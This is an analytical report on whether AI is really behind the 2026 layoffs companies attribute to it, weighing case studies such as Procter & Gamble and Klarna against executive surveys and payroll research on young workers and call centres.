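Procter & Gamble's plan is the largest of these cases outside technology, and it affects factories and warehouses instead of offices. On 19 November 2026 the company said it would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs, including contractors, by 2030 as it automates its supply chain, according to Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026). Luc Reynaert, the company's chief product supply officer, expected it to save $1.8 billion a year by the end of the decade, partly from the smaller workforce.

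P&G identified the work more precisely than most companies, but the Dow Jones report published by Morningstar describes automation and digital tools and never mentions AI. P&G did give AI as one of its reasons. However, factories have been replacing people with machines for two centuries, and nobody has separated what AI contributes from what conveyor systems and ordinary robots would do. P&G had also been working on the programme, Supply 3.0, for several years, so it did not invent an automation plan to follow the trend of 2026.

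P&G was not in serious trouble. Its sales rose 4% in the quarter to September, excluding acquisitions and currency movements, according to Trend's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026). But in October it had complained of a "challenging consumer environment" and higher costs for materials, energy and transport, according to Premium Beauty News' *Procter & Gamble to cut staff at its factories and distribution centers*. Business Quarter's *P&G targets major manufacturing workforce reductions* (2026) reports that the job cuts are part of a programme meant to save up to $10 billion over four financial years.

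P&G had announced another large cut in 2025, of up to 7,000 jobs outside manufacturing. When it explained that plan, it mentioned "right-sizing" its production, as well as digitization and automation. The company evidently cuts costs regularly, and some of the new reductions would probably have come without AI.

No one can yet check whether output will hold up, because most of the jobs still exist. According to Trend, P&G had 52,000 employees in the affected areas, in 35 countries. The plan would cut 10,400 to 15,600 of their jobs, plus some contractors. That is a decline of 5% to 9% a year over four years, and P&G could manage much of it by not replacing people who retire or resign.

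The top of that range is very close to the 15,790 cuts Challenger recorded for Ohio in November, so Challenger seems to have used P&G's highest figure and included jobs in other countries. If it also attributed all of them to AI, they made up about three-quarters of that month's AI-attributed cuts, though P&G might actually cut a third fewer jobs.

### The cases compared

| Case | Most likely kind of cut | Confidence | Evidence that matters most |
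|---|---|---|---|
| Block | A mixture of right-sizing, reorganisation around AI and anticipatory cuts, with some substitution in engineering | Moderate that it was mixed, low on the proportions | Dorsey admitted overhiring, but AI tools were making 15% of code changes |
| Atlassian | Budget shift, with some right-sizing | Moderate | The company said it was funding AI and sales |
| Snap | Mostly right-sizing under pressure from investors | Moderate | An activist fund had already asked for about 1,000 cuts |
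| Meta | Budget shift, with some right-sizing | Moderate | Its head of personnel linked the cuts to other investments |
| Oracle | Budget shift | Fairly low | Capital spending more than doubled while headcount was flat |
| Qantas | Offshoring, with AI largely a pretext | Fairly high | People in India will do the work before AI does |
| Salesforce support | Substitution | Moderate | AI handled about half the conversations, but the figures come from a seller of the software |
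| Klarna support | Substitution, mostly of contractors' work | Fairly high | The assistant's workload grew even after Klarna began to recruit people again |
| Procter & Gamble | Anticipatory cut, based on automation of all kinds | Moderate | The plan runs to 2030 and most of the jobs still exist |

The nine cases in the table are not a representative sample, so they can't show what share of layoffs use AI as a pretext, even if one or two of them did. Journalists write about large companies, mostly in technology, whose chief executives often speak publicly, and some of these cases became famous because people doubted the explanation. Small employers seldom make the news, whether they replace people with software or blame AI for a bad year. Block, Atlassian and Snap together announced about 6,600 cuts, equal to less than 5% of the AI-attributed total for the first 11 months of 2026.

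## What do executives tell researchers about AI and job cuts?

Most executives tell researchers that AI has not changed how many people they employ. Many of those who report cutting jobs because of AI made the cuts before it was doing the work. These answers support Droege's view that AI had replaced few workers by early 2026, but they also suggest that some of the managers who blamed AI were sincere.

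### What a confidential survey can reveal

An executive answering a central bank's questionnaire has no need to impress shareholders or placate a union, because the researchers publish only totals. If companies blame AI mainly for show, executives should report much smaller effects in these confidential surveys than employers claim publicly. Surveys also reach thousands of firms whose layoffs never make the news.

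*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation, reports the largest of the recent surveys. It covered nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Most of the answers came from long-running panels that central banks use to follow the economy. In the US and UK panels, staff recruit executives by telephone, confirm who they are and pay them nothing. Impostors can get into paid online surveys of senior executives much more easily, and in some surveys of hard-to-reach groups they have made up as many as 80% of respondents.

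Even an honest executive may not know how AI changed headcount. To work it out, they have to estimate how many people the company would employ without AI, and public claims are hard to check for the same reason. A finance chief may have approved a 5% cut without knowing whether each department chose its share because of AI. Many executives also have little experience using AI. Those in the four countries used it for about 1.5 hours a week on average, and 28% did not use it at all.

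Yotzov and colleagues asked how "the adoption of artificial intelligence technologies" had affected the number of employees. A company that dismissed people before adopting any AI could truthfully answer that adoption had made no difference. A company that left vacancies unfilled because of AI could report a fall in headcount without having laid anyone off.

### Nine in ten firms saw no effect

More than 90% of firms reported that AI had not affected their employment over the previous three years. The share was 95% in Germany, 89% in both the US and the UK, and 81% in Australia. Yotzov and colleagues weighted the answers by employment in every country except Australia, so large companies counted for far more than small ones, and small firms with no use for AI cannot explain the result.

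Executives chose among five answers, from an increase of more than 5% to a decrease of more than 5%. To calculate an average, the economists counted a small change as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. The average effect was a fall of 0.09% in the US and 0.14% in the UK, and a small rise in Germany and Australia. This method is imprecise for large changes. Block, which cut about 40% of its staff a few weeks after the survey ended, would have counted as a fall of 7.5%.

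A fall of 0.09% across roughly 135 million US private-sector jobs is about 120,000 jobs. By Challenger's count, US employers publicly blamed AI for 71,825 announced cuts from 2023 to the end of 2025. The survey estimate is imprecise and subtracts any jobs that AI created, but employers as a group do not seem to have blamed AI for more job losses in those years than executives privately thought it had caused. Individual companies could have exaggerated while others kept quiet. The survey ended before AI-attributed cuts surged in the spring of 2026, so it cannot show whether employers inflated those later claims.

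The same executives expected AI to have more effect over the next three years, reducing employment at their firms by 0.7% on average (1.2% in the US and 1.4% in the UK). That would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028, not counting any jobs at new companies. Only 8% of firms expected a fall of more than 5%, and 63% expected no effect.

About two-thirds of the expected reduction in the UK would come from hiring fewer people, according to a smaller group of firms that answered a follow-up question. Departures of existing employees would account for a fall of only about half a percent over three years. If companies elsewhere behave similarly, AI reduces employment mainly through lower hiring rather than layoffs, and a company that attributes a large layoff to AI is describing something unusual.

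Yotzov and colleagues also put the questions to about 3,000 US employees, who expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%, while executives expected it to reduce employment by 1.2%. This gives some support to Senator Warner's complaint that executives foresee cuts they do not talk about, although the expected cuts are small.

### The claim of nine times more AI layoffs

Fortune's March 2026 article *CFOs admit privately that AI layoffs will be 9x higher this year* (Angelo, 2026) described a survey of US finance chiefs that implied AI would eliminate about 502,000 jobs in 2026. That is roughly nine times the 55,000 or so layoffs that employers attributed to AI in 2025.

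The survey is sound. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 734 financial executives, surveyed around the end of 2025 by researchers at Duke University and two regional Federal Reserve banks. Each executive chose a range for the percentage by which AI would change their company's employment. The economists took the midpoint of each range, adjusted the sample to match the US mix of industries and company sizes, and calculated an expected fall in employment of just under 0.4% for 2026.

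Angelo calculated the ninefold rise, which no finance chief "admitted" to, by dividing the survey's projection by Challenger's count of announced job cuts for 2025. But the survey estimates the net change in employment, including jobs that companies never fill and jobs that AI creates. The finance chiefs' answers for 2025 implied essentially no effect, so a like-for-like comparison gives no meaningful multiple.

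The projection was also very uncertain. In the version of the paper that Baslandze and colleagues published that month, the 95% confidence interval ran from 78,000 to 925,000 jobs, or 1.4 to 17 times Challenger's figure. Their May revision narrowed the interval to about 260,000 to 740,000.

The central estimate is about one job in 270, which is as many people as US employers normally dismiss in nine or ten days. Angelo called the number a "rounding error" compared with the whole workforce, and quoted John Graham, one of the economists, saying that it was "not the doomsday job scenario" of the headlines. Graham would not rule out larger losses from 2028.

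The finance chiefs answered, in their own words, a question about which roles and responsibilities AI would replace. Among them, 44% mentioned some replacement, 50% said there would be none and 6% were unsure. Fortune also reported that the 44% planned AI-related job cuts, but a company can hand a responsibility such as data entry to AI and keep the person who used to do it. The firms that mentioned replacement expected their employment to fall by only 0.55% on average in 2026.

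Companies with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce their employment by 0.7%, while smaller ones expected slight growth. The largest expected fall was in finance, at 1.2%. On a scale from 0 to 4, the finance chiefs rated cutting labour costs at 2.0 as a reason for investing in AI and improving production efficiency at 2.9, though a more efficient company may also need fewer employees.

Bankers were much more pessimistic about other people's companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported that Goldman Sachs surveyed its own bankers in October 2025, and they predicted that financial institutions would cut headcount by 14% over three years and technology companies by 10%. Bankers discuss strategy with chief executives but do not run the companies' payrolls, so they may be repeating the ambitious plans that executives like to describe to investors.

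### Cutting before AI does the work

The best-known evidence that companies cut jobs in anticipation of AI comes from Thomas Davenport, a professor at Babson College, and Laks Srinivasan, who runs an AI advisory firm. They surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries and 32 industries, according to the Return on AI Institute's *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026). Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* reports that 39% had made low to moderate cuts in anticipation of AI and 21% had made large ones. Another 29% were hiring fewer people for the same reason. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had already put to use.

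Davenport and Srinivasan overstated the gap when they concluded that cuts in anticipation of AI were thirty times as common as cuts from using it. They divided 60% by 2%, but the 60% includes small cuts, while the 2% covers only large ones. Among large cuts alone, the ratio is 21% to 2%, or about ten to one. It is also unclear whether all the anticipatory cuts had happened, because the report, as quoted in HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*, describes them as "actual or planned".

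Scaled Agile, which backed the survey and issued the press release, also has a commercial interest in the findings, because it sells AI training and the report recommends more training for leaders and employees. That does not make the figures wrong. The sample may lean towards companies that are enthusiastic about AI, since 90% of the organisations reported getting value from it.

A tenfold gap is still large, and it fits what companies told Forrester's Gownder about their lack of working AI systems. It is good evidence that many managers who cut jobs "because of AI" did so before AI could do the work, but it doesn't show that they wanted to make the cuts anyway.

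In May, Angelo (2026) reported a related result from a Gartner survey of 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. About 80% of the companies had reduced their workforces, but those that had did not get higher returns. If AI had taken over the dismissed employees' work, the savings should eventually have raised returns. But it may have been too early to tell, and companies in trouble are more likely to cut jobs.

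### What firms reported during 2026

The regional Federal Reserve banks have run more recent surveys, and one covers the months when public blame on AI was highest. In August 2026 the New York Fed asked firms in New York and northern New Jersey about the previous six months. The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports that 4% of service firms that used AI had laid people off because of it, and no manufacturer had. About 15% of those service firms had hired fewer people because of AI and 13% had hired more, while just over a third had retrained staff.

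The 4% was up from 1% a year earlier. The share of service firms using AI also rose, from 40% to 61%, so the proportion of all service firms that had laid people off because of AI went from about 0.4% to 2.4%. That is a sixfold increase, but from a tiny base, as with Fortune's ninefold increase. The figures also vary a lot from year to year. In 2024, 10% of AI-using service firms had reported such layoffs, so the rise in 2026 may be partly due to which firms answered.

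The Dallas Fed's *Special Questions* (2026) surveyed 313 Texas executives in mid-May 2026 and found that two-thirds of their firms used AI. Executives listed many tasks they had handed to software, including coding, graphic design, customer support and order processing. Yet Hoodline (2026) reported that hiring had barely changed, and firms described productivity gains even where headcount had not changed. Emily Kerr, an economist at the Dallas Fed, said the big question was whether AI was "automating or augmenting workers". She and other researchers at the bank warned that the answers were subjective and did not prove that firms had laid off workers because of AI.

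The effect appears to be growing. S&P Global's *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (2026) put the net effect of AI on employment worldwide at −5 points over the past year, after a neutral or slightly positive earlier reading.

Executives have so far expected more cuts than they made. In the consultancy McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents thought AI would reduce their organisation's headcount within a year. A year later, only 14% said it had, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*. In the 2026 survey, 39% expected a reduction over the next year. If they overestimate by the same proportion as last time, about 17% will see a reduction.

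The New York Fed found a similar gap between the AI layoffs firms expected and those they later reported. In August 2025, 13% of service firms using AI expected to make AI layoffs in the next six months, about the same share as in 2024, according to *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025). Only 1% reported any in 2025, and 4% in 2026. The comparison is not exact, because each forecast covers the autumn and winter, while each August report covers the following spring and summer.

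### Why the results differ so much

| Survey | Who answered | Effect so far | Effect expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues, late 2025 to January 2026 | Nearly 6,000 executives, broad samples in four countries | None at over 90% of firms in three years | Employment down 0.7% in three years |
| Baslandze and colleagues, around the end of 2025 | 734 US financial executives, adjusted to match the economy | Essentially none in 2025 | Employment down just under 0.4% in 2026 |
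| Davenport and Srinivasan, published March 2026 | 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries | Large cuts from AI in use at 2% of organisations | Cuts in anticipation of AI at 60%, perhaps including planned ones |
| McKinsey, 2026 | Respondents to a global business survey | Headcount down at 14% of organisations in a year | Headcount down at 39% within a year |
| New York Fed, August 2026 | Firms in New York and northern New Jersey | Layoffs at 4% of AI-using service firms in six months | No comparable figure |

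Much of the apparent disagreement arises because some figures measure the share of companies and others the share of jobs. In the four-country survey, 26% of firms expected AI to reduce their employment, but the average expected fall was 0.7%. Both figures can be right because many companies can each lose a few jobs without much effect on total employment.

Company size explains some of the remaining difference between surveys. In both of the economists' surveys, large firms expect more cuts than small ones, probably because they have more people doing narrow, repetitive tasks. A survey of billion-dollar companies will therefore find more cuts than one that includes restaurants and builders.

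Company size cannot fully explain the gap between Davenport and Srinivasan's 60% and the 89% of US firms that reported no effect, however, because the US answers were weighted towards large employers. Timing explains little of it either, since both results cover the period up to early 2026. The difference in wording probably explains more. Executives who cut jobs in anticipation of AI would fit Davenport and Srinivasan's category, but might tell Yotzov and colleagues that adopting AI had not affected their headcount. The samples probably differ too, and the central banks' panels are more trustworthy for the economy as a whole. The 60% is better read as evidence that anticipatory cuts are common among companies keen on AI than as an estimate for all companies.

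The forecasts may also be out of date. Most were made around the end of 2025, roughly when Andreessen thought AI had become good enough to do the jobs companies were cutting. In the UK panel, the expected fall in employment had already grown from 0.8% to 1.4% in less than a year.

### Excuse or honest expectation?

Droege said companies were using AI as an excuse. For that to be true of cuts made in anticipation of AI, managers would have to be pretending to expect AI to do the work. The confidential forecasts suggest that many do expect it. Over a quarter of firms in the four-country survey predicted that AI would shrink their workforce, as did 39% of McKinsey's respondents, though an executive gains nothing by telling a central bank's researchers this. Executives have tended to predict too many cuts, but that looks more like over-optimism about the technology than deceit.

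Even a sincere forecast about AI can be convenient, because a chief executive who already wants a smaller payroll has a strong motive to believe a salesperson who promises that AI will make up the difference. None of these researchers asked whether the company would have made the same cuts without AI, which they would need to ask to test Droege's strict charge. The Resume.org survey of hiring managers came closer by asking about companies' motives for blaming AI, but its sample and wording were much weaker.

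The surveys do support the looser charge that companies overstated AI's role, at least against those that implied AI was already doing the work. Few companies made large cuts based on AI they were already using, and those that adjusted their staffing for AI in 2026 more often slowed hiring or retrained people than laid them off.

"Right-sizing" has less support. According to HCAMag, nearly a third of employers in a survey by the outplacement firm Careerminds had rehired for 25% to 50% of the roles they had cut, and another 35.6% had rehired for more than half. Some said their AI tools had underperformed or needed more human input than expected. The jobs they refilled were evidently not surplus, so these employers were more likely wrong about AI than using it as an excuse.

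## What do employment records show?

Employment records show little sign that AI has caused many layoffs, but they give fairly good evidence that employers are hiring fewer young people for work AI can do. Droege's claim was only about layoffs, so he could be right even if AI is already keeping some people from getting jobs. Payroll files and government statistics have an advantage over press releases and executives' estimates because they count people in jobs, whatever reason an employer gives for a change.

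### Comparing jobs that AI can and can't do

Most studies of these records use the same method. Economists estimate each occupation's AI exposure, the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. They then compare employment in more and less exposed occupations before and after AI tools spread. They usually date that spread from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the number of bookkeepers falls by 5% while the number of roofers rises by 5%, something that affected all jobs equally, such as population growth, can't explain the difference.

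But bookkeepers differ from roofers in other ways. People in jobs exposed to AI are more likely to work in offices, have degrees and be able to work from home. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, technology companies had just hired too many people, and the pandemic had disrupted the education of students who would soon be looking for work. Any of these could have hurt office workers more than roofers at about the time AI tools arrived. Most of the argument over these studies is about whether researchers have ruled out these other explanations.

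### The mix of jobs has changed slowly

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, looked for signs that AI was changing the whole labour market. According to the newsletter writer Dave Friedman, its researchers built an "occupational dissimilarity index" from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households. Such an index usually adds up the changes in every occupation's share of employment, counting rises and falls alike, and halves the total. If clerks went from 10% of workers to 7% and nurses from 5% to 8%, the index would be 3%, because 3% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the old mix. The researchers compared the pace of change since ChatGPT's release with the pace after the arrival of personal computers and the internet.

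Their first analysis covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. They wrote for Brookings that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should have been working in the jobs at greatest risk, but they found a mostly stable labour market. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* describes what appears to be a later update, which similarly found that AI had only a modest effect on employment and that people from highly exposed jobs were not staying unemployed longer than before.

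Friedman objects that the categories are too coarse. An accountant who now spends the day checking an AI system's work is still an accountant, so the index doesn't change. The index also takes no account of age, so it wouldn't show that one firm had stopped recruiting junior accountants while others hired experienced ones. The Yale results are good evidence against a sudden upheaval across the economy, but they don't reliably show what happened to any one group of workers.

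### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied a narrower group using much more detailed records. The records come from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms that together employ more than 26 million US workers. The main sample includes between 3.5 million and 5 million people each month, all full-time employees under 70 at firms that stayed in the records from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using ratings of each occupation's tasks by OpenAI's GPT-4.

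The records show no widespread loss of jobs across all ages. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups, it grew by about 10%.

The result was very different for people aged 22 to 25. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people in each kind of job at the start, there were about 89 in exposed jobs and 110 in the others at the end. Since 89 is 19% less than 110, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other jobs. Almost half of that gap comes from growth in the other jobs rather than from the fall in exposed jobs.

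The gap was 15% in data to July 2025 and widened by four points over the next 11 months. It opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Young workers became less likely to leave their employers, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Workers are aged 22 to 25 for only four years, so employment in that age group falls quickly when companies hire less, even if they keep all their current staff.

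Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a study of California unemployment insurance claims, in which Hyman and colleagues found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI. But fewer hires explain the gap among young workers in the ADP records, and a layoff announcement would not cover a drop in hiring.

How people use AI in an occupation also seems to matter. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes an index that classifies requests to Claude by whether they hand a task over to the model (automation) or use it to help a person. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where a large share of use was automation. In occupations where people mainly used Claude for help, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. The link with automation was also weaker in each successively older age group. This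 pattern fits an AI explanation better than one based on interest rates or overhiring, although Claude's users may not be typical of everyone who uses AI at work.

### Interest rates, overhiring and timing

Critics have suggested several other causes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of them by adjusting for other characteristics of each occupation and checking whether the gap shrank. The table uses a sample of firms going back to 2018 and compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth.

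| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, November 2022 to June 2026 | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | ±8 |
| Whether people can do the job remotely | −17.3 points | ±8 |
| Share of job postings that offer remote work | −15.2 points | ±9 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points | ±10 |
| Interest rates, posted remote work and degrees together | −8.0 points | ±11 |

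Interest rates make almost no difference, because the jobs most sensitive to them tend to be in industries such as construction, where AI exposure is low. However, the measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected software companies that relied on cheap money.

Overhiring is the explanation closest to Droege's idea of right-sizing. Young people in exposed jobs did unusually well early in the pandemic. Their employment rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The gap was back to roughly its old level by November 2022, and a correction should have stopped there, but the fall continued for more than three years. It looks much the same if computer occupations are left out. Overhiring alone therefore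 explains less than half of the fall since the peak, because only about 13 of the 30 points reverse the earlier gain.

The timing fits the AI explanation less well. The simple comparison shows young workers in exposed jobs falling behind from late 2022, when hardly any employer could have reorganised its work around ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen acknowledged in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that something besides AI probably caused at least part of the early decline. When they adjusted for changes in each firm's total employment, the fall became noticeable only in 2024. AI is a more believable cause of a decline that starts then, but it can't explain the whole gap since 2022. In August, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reported that the adjusted estimates had become more sensitive to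 how the analysis was set up.

Education is the biggest problem. Adjusting for the share of workers with a degree halves the gap, and in the sample that starts in 2021 it cuts the gap from 19 points to 6, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, or the market for graduates may have weakened for some other reason. Alternatively, AI may be best at the written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. These records can't show which explanation is right.

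Researchers also disagree about whether remote work explains the link between AI exposure and employment. Using online professional profiles and job postings, Lambert and Schindler found that the link became much weaker once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with the payroll data and still found that AI exposure predicted fewer young people among new hires.

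### Do other records agree?

ADP's payroll sample has too many large firms and manufacturers, and too few shops and restaurants, to represent the whole economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, for 2022 to 2024. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the payroll records but only 2 points in the survey, which is within the survey's margin of error.

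In professional, information and financial services, though, the two sources almost agreed, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. Most of the disagreement came from education, health care and public administration, and changes in how the Census Bureau weighted its survey may explain some of it. There is therefore good evidence that young people's employment fell in the kinds of office where people use AI most, but the 19% figure is probably too high for the whole country.

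Government payroll records support the same conclusion. Tucker (2026), in the Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired*, grouped workers by industry and state and compared the groups by AI exposure. In the most exposed fifth, hires of people aged 22 to 24 fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, and employment in that age group fell by 12% over the next ten quarters. Tucker estimates that changes in interest-rate policy could account for up to a quarter of young workers' relative decline, but found no sign that these changes explain the sudden drop in hires.

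AI doesn't easily explain such a sudden decline either. Few employers can have put ChatGPT to serious use within months of its release. Some may have held back on hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, but that would have taken a lot of foresight in early 2023. It seems more likely that something else started the decline and that AI has since contributed to it.

A general shortage of vacancies may be part of the answer. The economists William Rodgers and Alice Kassens describe a "low-hire, low-fire" economy, in which companies keep their staff but recruit few new people, according to Higher Ed Dive. This hurts young people most because they don't yet have jobs. Rodgers and Kassens linked about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills. That effect of AI would come from employers asking for different skills, not from software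 doing the work. *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, also attributes much of young graduates' trouble to low hiring, and finds no large job losses caused by AI in high-tech industries.

On this evidence, AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some office occupations, but by less than the headline 19%. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, likewise concludes that the effect on total employment is probably small but that AI may partly explain new graduates' difficulties.

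### Firms that spend money on AI

AI exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, not whether an employer uses it. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) comes closer to measuring use by linking AI spending records from Ramp, a company card and bill payment provider, to workforce data for 21,559 US firms. Firms that spent heavily on AI increased their employment by about 10% after adopting it, and their entry-level staff by 12%. Employment at firms that spent little did not change significantly.

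The growth took place over two years. In their first three months, the heavy spenders paid an average of $33.67 per employee per month and the light spenders paid $2.78, according to PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*. OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, has offered one reason AI might lead to more hiring. When AI makes something cheaper to produce, customers may buy so much more of it that the firm needs extra people.

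But a firm that is already doing well has both the money to try new software and a reason to hire. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that it is hard for such studies to separate the effect of AI from whatever led the firm to adopt it. Spending was also modest, at $33.67 a month per employee, or about $400 a year, which suggests that firms gave people a tool rather than replacing a department.

Even if AI made these firms grow, they may have grown by taking customers from competitors, as Droege expected. A study of the firms that adopted AI would then count their gains but miss the job losses elsewhere. Kharazian and Stevens also work for Ramp, which sells its finance software as an AI product, and Simon works for Revelio Labs, which compiled the workforce data from public professional profiles, as HCAMag's *Companies spending most on AI are hiring faster than everyone else* explains.

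The study is still useful evidence about layoffs. If firms that buy AI usually keep hiring, a company that cuts a tenth of its staff and credits AI is an exception. It may have used AI far more extensively than most, but it is also reasonable to suspect another reason for the cuts.

### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the US had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the pre-pandemic trend had continued, Irwin and Brown reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). The estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. Their researchers extended the 2005–2019 trend in white-collar employment to the present and got about 33.4 million jobs, compared with an actual number of about 31.9 million.

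The researchers wrote that the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place" rather than being laid off, which agrees with the payroll studies. They cautioned that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom might have contributed, so the 1.5 million figure is not an estimate of jobs lost to AI.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed growth trend. If white-collar employment would have grown half a percentage point a year more slowly than the researchers assumed, the expected number would be about 3.4% lower after the roughly seven years since 2019, or 32.25 million. The gap would then shrink from 1.5 million to 350,000. With growth about two-thirds of a point a year slower, there would be no gap. An ageing population could easily slow growth by that much.

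A later starting year could also make the gap larger. The years from 2005 to 2019 include the financial crisis, which pulls down the average. White-collar industries grew steadily in the 2010s, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026). A trend drawn only from those years would probably be steeper.

The researchers also report, without relying on a trend, that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. But April 2023 came shortly after the hiring boom, so some of those white-collar jobs might not have lasted anyway.

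"White-collar" may also be a loose description. In February the Burning Glass Institute used the term for finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services. The November report's total of about 32 million jobs would fit that definition. If the report used it, the total includes everyone in those industries, whatever their job. Professional and business services include administrative support and waste management, so some of the missing "office workers" could be cleaners or refuse collectors.

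These industries lost a net total of only 15,000 jobs in the year to November 2026, a year when employers blamed AI for more than 140,000 announced cuts. Professional and business services gained 197,000 jobs, while information lost 109,000 and financial activities lost 103,000, according to Wolf Street's *Where Are the Jobs?* (2026). Most of the decline since 2023 therefore happened before employers began to blame AI so often, and before AI tools were as good as they were in 2026. This supports overhiring as a cause of the earlier losses.

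The information industry lost about 4% of its jobs in a year, which is a substantial decline. The industry includes software publishers, film companies and telecommunications, and its employment has fallen back to its 2015 level. However, Wolf Street notes that many of its workers moved to similar jobs at workplaces that the government assigns to other industries. The financial activities sector includes mortgage lenders and brokers, whose business collapsed when interest rates rose in 2022.

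The Burning Glass researchers' most useful evidence about AI is less dramatic than the 1.5 million figure. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries where AI use is widespread, but had hardly changed in the economy as a whole. This comparison doesn't depend on a long-term trend, and it again suggests that AI has slightly reduced hiring of beginners.

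### Call centres

Call-centre work shows the clearest decline of any single occupation. Revelio Labs reported in October 2026, in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, that employment in the world's call centres had grown for more than a decade to a peak in December 2023 and had since fallen 5.3%. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. It is also what we would expect given that AI took over a large share of customers' enquiries at Salesforce and Klarna.

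In a rich country, a decline could mean that the work has moved abroad, as Qantas's office work is about to do. AI may encourage this. An early AI tool that translated listings on eBay increased international exports by 17.5%, according to research described by Fortune (2026). Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, said in the same article that "we can trade labor more easily across countries" when language is less of a barrier. Contact-centre and outsourcing companies in the Philippines added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to industry figures reported by *The Straits Times*.

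But moving a job from Ohio to Manila doesn't change the world total, so offshoring alone can't explain why that total fell. The global figure is therefore better evidence of AI's effect than a national one would be, but it isn't proof. Better websites and apps also reduce calls, and call-centre workers may be less likely than engineers to keep the online profiles that Revelio counts.

The decline has also been slow, at about 2% a year. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the call-centre workers who moved on found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. If AI is the main cause, it has so far reduced jobs gradually in one of the occupations best suited to automation, and lowered pay for many of those who leave. This is consistent with Droege's view that there was no "apocalypse" under way.

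### Unemployment, jobs and vacancies in late 2026

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment still fell to 4%. The jobs figure comes from a survey of employers and the unemployment rate from a survey of households, and unemployment can also fall because people stop looking for work.

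The industries most exposed to AI added about 13,000 jobs between them that month, so the month's job losses are not a sign of AI. Professional and business services gained 17,000 jobs and information gained 1,000, while financial activities lost 5,000. Restaurants, hotels and other leisure businesses lost 31,000. According to Wolf Street, building data centres for AI also supported employment in construction and manufacturing over the year.

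Job openings in office work have been increasing. *Job openings jump in AI-vulnerable fields* (Irwin, 2026) reports that total openings rose by 214,000 in October, reaching 4.6% of all filled and unfilled jobs, the highest rate since May 2024. Openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, so they must have fallen by about 56,000 in the rest of the economy.

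If AI had made office workers unnecessary, companies in these industries would have little reason to advertise for more of them. But employers hired at the same rate in October as in September, so the openings had not yet led to more hiring. One month is also a short time. Employers may be looking for experienced analysts while no longer recruiting graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also mention research suggesting that AI makes it easier to post jobs that employers have less intention of filling.

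### Fewer hires and more layoffs

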